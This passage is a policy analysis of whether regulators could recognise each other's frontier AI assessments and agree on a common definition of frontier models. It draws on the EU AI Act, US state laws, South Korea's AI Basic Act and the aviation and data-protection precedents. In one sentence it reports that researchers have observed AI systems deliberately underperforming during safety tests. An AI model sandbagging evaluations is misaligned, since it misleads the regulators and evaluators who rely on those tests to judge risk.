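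Frontier models have a separate procedure. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office evaluates them itself, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission chooses these experts. The Commission can issue an open call, draw on a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It can dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. The regulation doesn't require experts to be based in the EU, so an American or British evaluator could apply if the terms of the call allowed it. But that evaluator would be working for the Commission, so the Commission still wouldn't be accepting a foreign government's assessment.

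Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers models with systemic risk, offers a better route to accepting foreign tests and audits. Providers that follow neither an approved code of practice nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A provider could include an American audit or a British test report in its evidence. The Commission could accept it for that provider without any international agreement, but the next provider would have to make its own case.

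### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The EU and the United States have had an aviation safety agreement since May 2011. When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates that approval for Europe. For an Airbus, the agencies swap roles. EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* describes a joint plan under which, depending on the risk, the validating agency would accept the certifying agency's findings without further technical review.

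Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found flawed software and poor oversight. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, so EASA was partly relying on Boeing when it relied on the FAA.

EASA grounded the MAX one day before the FAA did. After its own review, it allowed the aircraft to fly again in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. That month its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved (AIN, *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft*, 2021). Air Freight News quoted him as saying "We have stopped this trend" and reported that EASA would also look more closely at aircraft from Canada and Brazil.

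The agreement survived. In March 2026, EASA's new director, Florian Guillermet, told Reuters that the agency and the FAA were working as "trustful partners". The FAA later announced that both had pledged to exchange more information on safety oversight and share operational data.

EASA could do more checking without ending the agreement because it had its own engineers and the legal power to refuse an aircraft. Both agencies also cover the same products, since US and EU airlines can fly an airliner only after their own side's regulator has approved it. Without those conditions, the EU would have had to either trust the FAA completely or end the agreement.

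Frontier AI has a weakness similar to the one the crashes exposed. Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and the risk summaries they publish under California's law describe that work. California's receipt of a summary doesn't mean an official has repeated the tests. If the Commission accepted the summary because it came through California's system, two regulators would appear to support results that neither had checked.

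### Data protection and the European court

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. The European Commission can issue an "adequacy decision" for a country if it finds that the country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without further safeguards. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

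The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has struck down two such decisions for the United States. The first, Safe Harbour, from 2000, let American companies certify their own compliance with a list of privacy principles. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how extensively American intelligence agencies collected data from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then challenged Facebook's data transfers. In 2015 the Court annulled the decision because American security demands overrode the privacy principles and Europeans had no effective legal remedy. It also found that the Commission had never properly established that American law gave adequate protection.

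The replacement, Privacy Shield, began in 2016 and added an official in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints. The Court annulled it in 2020 because American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and the official couldn't issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. The Court allowed no transition period, although more than 5,000 companies had joined. Many had to rely instead on standard contract terms, which the Court left in place under stricter conditions.

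The Commission's third decision, adopted in 2023, rests on an executive order by President Biden that limited surveillance and created a special review court. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the decision, and the challenger appealed to the Court of Justice. A later president could revoke the executive order, as President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI.

Both annulled decisions failed because of surveillance law, which privacy officials don't control. An EU decision recognizing California's AI rules could have the same problem, because even if the rules matched the European ones, Congress could preempt them or federal officials could classify the test results. The Commission would also need new legislation to make a general equivalence decision, because the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no counterpart to an adequacy decision.

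### Models that only one side covers

A regulator can accept another jurisdiction's assessment only if one exists. For example, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP normally needs a risk assessment in the EU but not in California, so the Commission would have no Californian assessment to accept.

By CSIS's count, only about a sixth of the notable models above the EU's threshold were also above California's. Even if the EU had agreed to recognize every assessment that California requires, the rest of those models would have been left out.

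A small developer can have the same problem with a larger model. A firm with $100 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to publish only California's basic report, which the Commission can't treat as a risk assessment.

A developer can volunteer an assessment of a smaller model. It might already have tested the model for hacking or help with biological weapons, and California encourages developers to disclose more than the law requires. But California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies only to frontier models. If the volunteered assessment were misleading, the state probably couldn't penalize the developer under that provision, and the Commission would have to rely on its own powers.

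California could recognize European assessments more easily than the EU could recognize Californian ones. Any model above California's threshold is also above the EU's, so a European assessment should normally exist if the developer sells the model in Europe. California could therefore accept many assessments, while the EU would receive few in return. The exchange would be much more equal if California lowered its threshold to 10^25, as the AB 1 bill proposes.

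### Too few auditors and no common test

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and the White House Accord requires the companies that joined it to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Foreign regulators could in time recognize these auditors' work. But Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify in Illinois at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

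The European Commission also reported delays in designating conformity assessment bodies under the AI Act, and those bodies assess only high-risk systems.

Illinois audits and European evaluations also cover different things. The Illinois auditor checks only whether a company complies with the state's rules, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Evaluators working for the Commission would examine the model itself to investigate its risks or its provider's compliance.

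The two kinds of assessor also have different access. In Illinois, a developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters and source code, including at every level available to the provider's own staff. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. A regulator reading an Illinois audit report would have to check whether the auditor had run any tests.

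A firm couldn't easily work for both governments either. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that audits a developer every year under Illinois law would always have such a contract, which would count against it but not automatically disqualify it. The same is true of specialist evaluators that AI companies regularly hire, so the Commission may find the most experienced people hardest to appoint.

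Secrecy is another problem with federal testing. If the National Security Agency found that a model fell below its classified cyber threshold, the Commission couldn't tell whether the model had failed to break into a bank's network or had never been tested on that task. The United States could share the tests with a close intelligence partner such as Britain, but sharing them with the Commission would be harder. Even if the Commission received them, it couldn't fully explain its decision to the public.

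### Who could make an agreement

The FAA certifies American aircraft under federal law, so the federal government can both make an aviation agreement and carry it out. For frontier AI, those powers are split between the federal government and the states. The federal government could still promise to share results from CAISI, its civilian testing body, but it couldn't guarantee that every developer would take part, because CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements.

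Britain would be in a similar position. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the most experienced government testers, and the EU could learn a good deal from their results. However, Britain has no frontier AI law that would let it accept European assessments in return, so the arrangement would amount to sharing evidence.

An agreement with China faces a more basic obstacle. The assessments measure different things, so neither side could accept the other's without giving up the main purpose of its own. To file a public chatbot in China, a company mainly tests whether its answers are acceptable to the authorities. A chatbot could pass and still be able to guide someone through making a pathogen. If a Western laboratory showed that its model gives no useful help with weapons, a Chinese regulator still wouldn't know how the model discusses the Communist Party.

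If Chinese officials added a test for loss of human control to the filing procedure, the two sides could recognize that test alone. Western regulators could then consider its results, provided they could see how the testers had obtained them.

### Joint testing and crosswalks

Government institutes have begun some of the technical work that recognition would need. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network, which doesn't include China, later changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

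In the network's first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. It included tests of hacking and of whether agents leaked sensitive information.

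Differences in how tests are run matter a great deal for recognition. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 10 percent of attempts. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, while one who gives it 20 independent attempts has about an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Both may report their results accurately and still disagree about whether the model can do the task. A regulator therefore needs to know the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the exact version of the model before it can use another tester's result.

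In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They could compare methods and findings, but neither institute was a regulator, and their results didn't determine either model's legal status.

A crosswalk is a document that matches the requirements of one set of rules with those of another. In October 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Singaporean agency published one for their voluntary AI frameworks, which showed companies where the two overlapped. Neither framework was written specifically for frontier models.

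A crosswalk for frontier laws could match the European Code's rules on incident reports with those in the American states. It would show that reporting a fatal loss of control within 72 hours meets the European deadline and all three state deadlines. It would also show which requirements have no match in the state laws, such as the Code's required assessment of harmful manipulation. A crosswalk would save a developer's lawyers some work, but each regulator can still demand its own report.

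### Whether recognition would lower standards

International bodies have proposed going further. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), by United Nations University's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that governments should recognize each other's core safety standards and align their laws with international technical standards. Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored each model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also treats mutual recognition as a way to make different national rules work together without making them identical.

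The passport would help most with evidence that any regulator could use, such as a record of which version of a model was tested and which tools it had. But Marwala doesn't specify who would check the records or how a country could withdraw its acceptance. Juha Heikkilä, an AI adviser at the European Commission, argued in the ITU report that trust depends on knowing how effectively countries put their rules into practice. A passport from a country that never inspects its developers would therefore be of little use to other regulators.

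Marwala fears that uncoordinated rules will cause a race to the bottom as developers move to lenient countries. The main objection to mutual recognition is that it could speed up this race. If the EU accepted assessments from ten countries, a developer might seek approval in the most lenient one and use that approval everywhere. Each government would then have a reason to make its assessment less demanding to attract developers, and the weakest assessment would in effect become the European standard.

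Experience with data protection suggests this isn't inevitable. Japan adopted extra privacy rules for European data before the Commission recognized its system in 2019, and the United States created its special review court to win back recognition. A government with a large market can use recognition to raise foreign standards, but only if it is willing to refuse it. The two annulled decisions show that commercial and diplomatic pressure can lead the Commission to accept inadequate protections, which judges then have to correct years later.

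Regulators can reduce the risk by accepting a foreign regulator's test results but drawing their own conclusions. Suppose AISI tests a model's hacking ability and gives the developer a detailed report, which the developer sends to the AI Office. The AI Office could accept the measurements and skip those tests, but still decide for itself whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It could also require separate tests for manipulation. If AISI's methods later proved unreliable, the AI Office could stop using its reports without ending a treaty or changing any law.

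Acceptance could also expire. The European Commission set a four-year limit on its 2021 decision accepting Britain's data protection as adequate, but AI models change much faster than privacy laws. The result of a test of a model's hacking ability might need to lapse whenever the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools.

This approach still requires officials who can recognize a bad test. EASA could return to checking Boeing's designs because it had kept its own engineers. The Commission's small unit for evaluating models would need to repeat some foreign tests to know which to trust.

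## A common international definition

A common definition would help with models that only one side regulates, which mutual recognition doesn't, because the countries that adopted it would at least be regulating the same models. Its value would depend on how much law the EU, the US federal government and China each had to change, whether one country could check another's classifications, and whether the definition covered the models that matter. A good test case is the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by a company with billions in revenue, because the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk and California doesn't regulate it.

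### A shared compute band

The most specific proposal for a shared compute threshold comes from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It calls for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control, and would leave most AI regulation to each country. According to an article reprinted by GCSP, the compact would apply to models trained with at least roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the earlier state of the art. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the report's launch, quotes the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, as saying that countries can agree on this level of compute.

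A band would still let countries choose different thresholds within it. If the EU chose 10^26 and China chose 10^27, their laws would differ by a factor of ten, as the EU's and California's do now.

The model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the whole band, so it would not be covered. The European Commission could raise its threshold to 10^26 without amending the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues have recommended that figure. But by CSIS's May 2026 count, about fifteen of the eighteen models above 10^25 would then lose the presumption of systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois already use the 10^26 threshold but would have to add the capability condition. Congress would have to pass a law, and China would have to create a new category.

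A model must meet both the compute and capability conditions, so the capability condition narrows the definition further. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models a month apart. If the first is far more capable than any earlier model and the second only matches it, a strict reading would exclude the second. The compute condition would also exclude the Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations.

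Checking another country's compute figures is harder than comparing thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to verify the compute that companies report. Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres or add up work split among several suppliers. Power meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

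Chips that count their own operations would give better evidence, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, inspectors could rely on them between mid-2032 and early 2035. Until then, a compute treaty would depend largely on companies' own figures.

### A capability definition kept by a technical body

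The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, argues that the current compute thresholds have no strong technical basis. It recommends that Congress direct CAISI, the federal testing body, to define frontier models by the capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm. CAISI would consult industry and update the definition regularly.

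For international use, other governments would have to accept an American agency's definition or let a body in which they have a say set the definition. The network of government AI institutes could be that body, but China isn't a member.

The EU would have the least to change. The Commission can already specify capability benchmarks through delegated acts, so it could adopt an internationally agreed set of tests without new legislation. The United States would need an act of Congress, and the NSA might still keep its separate, secret threshold. China would again have to create a new category, this time based on tests, and the definition would have no chance of adoption there unless China had helped write them.

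This definition would cover the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if it did well enough on the tests. It would also cover an equally capable distilled model, which a compute band would miss. However, the developer couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered.

Whether another country could repeat the tests would depend on how the developer released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission. A Chinese official testing a closed American model would need access from the company, and safeguards in the public version might hide what the model can do. ICT4Peace also lists deliberate underperformance during safety tests among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI systems.

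Experts haven't settled on either compute or capability thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that participants disagreed about the role of compute thresholds, and that the limits of current evaluations made capability thresholds hard to set and apply.

The Center for Data Innovation also wants to keep the regulated category small. That aim will conflict with a test of dangerous capability once many developers can build models that meet the test's threshold. The technical body would then have to either let the category grow or raise the threshold and exempt models that were still dangerous.

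### Anthropic's test of the developer

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a regulatory framework that sets thresholds for both the model and its developer. A developer would be covered if it built models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation.

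Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria for coverage every year. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may become necessary if dangerous models come to need less compute.

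Anthropic's plan would cover the company in the test case if AI were its main business. A retailer with billions in sales that trained the same model would be exempt if it earned $200 million from AI and spent $400 million on AI research, although it would meet the revenue threshold in the American state laws. A start-up that earned $50 million and spent $2 billion a year on research would be covered by the plan but would not count as large under the state laws.

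The framework also addresses part of the problem that Kaplan's disclosure revealed. Once one model brings a company under the rules, the risk report must cover every model the company offers to outsiders, including those below 10^25 FLOP, and any substantially riskier models it uses internally. A company that only distilled other companies' models and never passed 10^25 FLOP itself would still fall outside the rules.

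Replacing existing definitions with Anthropic's test would require the EU to amend the AI Act, because the Act's presumption applies whatever the provider earns. But governments could agree on the test as a minimum and let each country cover more models. The EU would then barely have to change which models it covers. The American states would have to lower their threshold to a tenth of its current level and add the spending test. The US federal government and China would both need new laws.

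A foreign regulator could check some of the financial figures, but many listed companies don't report AI income separately, and a state-funded laboratory may publish no accounts. Still, a company would find it hard to completely hide $1 billion a year in AI spending.

Anthropic wrote the framework mainly for the US federal government and encourages other governments to adapt it. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome because the rules would bind it but exempt smaller competitors.

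### A list of names or a loose description

Governments could avoid measurement by agreeing on a list of models. Sexton's May 2026 list, which was only meant to inform policymakers, shows how hard such a list would be to maintain. It named Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's frontier model, although the company had already given selected partners access to the stronger Mythos. A list of companies would need fewer updates, but it would miss new entrants and cover every minor product from the firms on it.

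The United States has shown that it can act against named models by placing export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Commission already has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it could add a model named by other governments only if the model met the AI Act's criteria. China would need rules that attached duties to the listed models. Each government would also have a reason to keep its own companies' models off the common list and put foreign competitors' models on it. The model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would be covered only if the negotiators agreed to name it, and they couldn't name an unreleased model they didn't know about.

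A description like the one in the Seoul commitments would be much easier to agree on. Governments could endorse "today's most advanced models" without changing any law, since the words create no duty. But they could still apply different thresholds. The EU could say the model in the test case fits the description, California could say it doesn't, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Such loose wording can still be enough to start negotiations. According to the GCSP article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But the two governments would need a more exact definition to decide which models to protect.

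The four constructed models from the earlier comparison would fare as follows.

| Proposed definition | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, large company | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, firm earning $100 million | 8 × 10^24 FLOP, distilled and near the frontier | 2 × 10^26 FLOP, never released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute band with capability condition | Not covered | Depends on the exact threshold and its capabilities | Not covered | Depends on the exact threshold and its capabilities |
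| Capability definition | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | Probably covered | Covered only if the testers get access and it meets the standard |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered if AI revenue or spending is high enough | Covered if the firm spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Included in the risk report only if another model brings its developer under the rules | Covered if AI revenue or spending is high enough |
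| Named list | Covered if named | Covered if named | Covered if named | Probably unknown to other governments |
| Seoul wording | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |

### South Korea's three tests

South Korea has already combined a compute threshold with a capability condition. Its AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in the details took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, explains that a model must meet three tests before its developer has the law's frontier safety duties:

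- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It represents state-of-the-art technology.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives the compute figure as a total; Eichen wrongly gives it "per second". South Korea's government took the American threshold into account when it chose the figure.

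*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no model anywhere met all the criteria. Yet Epoch AI estimated that three models already on the market were above 10^26 FLOP. Korean officials may have doubted the estimates, or they may have thought the models failed one of the other criteria. Either way, the existing law closest to the band proposal initially covered no models. The model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fail the first criterion.

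South Korea also borrowed from Europe. Under its rules, a company that substantially modifies someone else's model can take on the developer's duties, and retraining at least a third of the model's parameters is one sign of a substantial modification. The European guidelines also use a third, but of the original training compute. The two tests can give different results because a company could adjust every parameter with very little compute.

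Enforcement in South Korea will be light at first. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, and fines can't exceed 30 million won (about $20,000).

### Twenty middle powers

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the EU and 19 countries and territories that they considered important to AI governance but home to no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. Five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026 and found 101 that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

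The researchers recorded whether each text defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, and how a model met that definition. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition. Fifteen of those covered models that fitted a written description or produced a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also used numerical thresholds and powers to designate models.

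Only five of the 20 binding laws defined general-purpose AI or something similar, compared with nearly half of the non-binding texts, such as guidance and strategies. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

These results don't support the GCSP article's claim that a rough consensus is forming around compute. The article also counts Brazil among the countries that have passed laws, but Schwab and colleagues found that Brazil's main AI bill was still pending at the end of July. To the extent that countries are converging on a standard, most are adopting descriptions in non-binding documents.

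The study's percentages don't apply to the world as a whole, because the authors chose the sample for its range. They also built their framework partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU's definitions came out the most complete. They used AI-assisted translation for Korean and three other languages, although they checked the results.

Schwab and colleagues studied countries without frontier developers, and their sample shows how much that category depends on the definition of a frontier model. They included France because outside estimates put every model from Mistral, its leading developer, at or below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Sexton had listed Mistral Large 3 as a frontier model two months earlier. By CSIS's count in May, no Chinese model was above the threshold either, so China might also have qualified for the study on compute alone, but Schwab and colleagues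 treated it as home to frontier developers.

### What international texts contain now

The only binding international treaty on AI doesn't distinguish frontier models from other AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. China took no part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues note that the treaty's definition of an AI system follows the wording of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The treaty gives signatories no specific duties for general-purpose models.

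The convention shows how a definition can spread. The OECD's wording was not binding, but treaty negotiators could use it ready-made. A technical body could prepare a definition of frontier models in the same way, before governments are ready to attach duties to it. Countries would still adopt it unevenly. The OECD also distinguishes a model from the system built around it, but many of the definitions that Schwab and colleagues collected don't make clear which they cover.

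The G7's Hiroshima Process, in which seven large democracies agreed on voluntary guidance in 2023, came closer to a frontier category. The guidance applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. Schwab and colleagues identify it as the first multilateral text to define its scope by capability. But like the Seoul wording, the phrase comes without a test for which systems qualify. The G20's 2019 AI principles apply to AI systems in general, so they give Britain little to build on for its G20 presidency in 2027.

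Two initiatives in November 2026 added political pressure but did not settle the definition. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If governments accept that timetable, they will have until about November 2027 to decide which systems the framework covers.

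### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and their definitions have often reflected what they were willing to ban. In a 2018 position paper, China listed the features a weapon must have to count as autonomous, including that nobody could stop it once it had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so they would give up little by banning it. UN guidance uses a much broader definition, which covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

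A shared definition wouldn't have settled whether to have a treaty on autonomous weapons. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the United States preferred voluntary rules and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports broad support for binding rules, though JURIST describes some of the 98 states as only open to negotiating them. The convention under review works by consensus, so a few opponents could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

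The delegates gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Frontier AI talks could stall in the same way. If the United States wants voluntary testing and the EU wants enforceable duties, agreeing on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP won't resolve the dispute. Each government may also push for a definition that excludes its own companies.

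The comparison with autonomous weapons has limits. Governments buy those weapons and keep many details secret, while companies sell most frontier models to the public, so foreign officials can at least test the released versions. Developers can also count training compute, an imperfect measure, but there is no comparable measure of a weapon's autonomy. Frontier AI rules also don't need the consent of 128 countries. California can lower its threshold to the EU's without Russia's agreement, and a small group of governments could adopt a common definition before others join.

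A treaty could also postpone the definition by starting with general commitments and leaving the details to later protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests that a core group of countries could adopt such a protocol first. The treaty could instead set a provisional threshold and let a technical body revise it, much as Biden's 2023 order left the final definition to the Department of Commerce.
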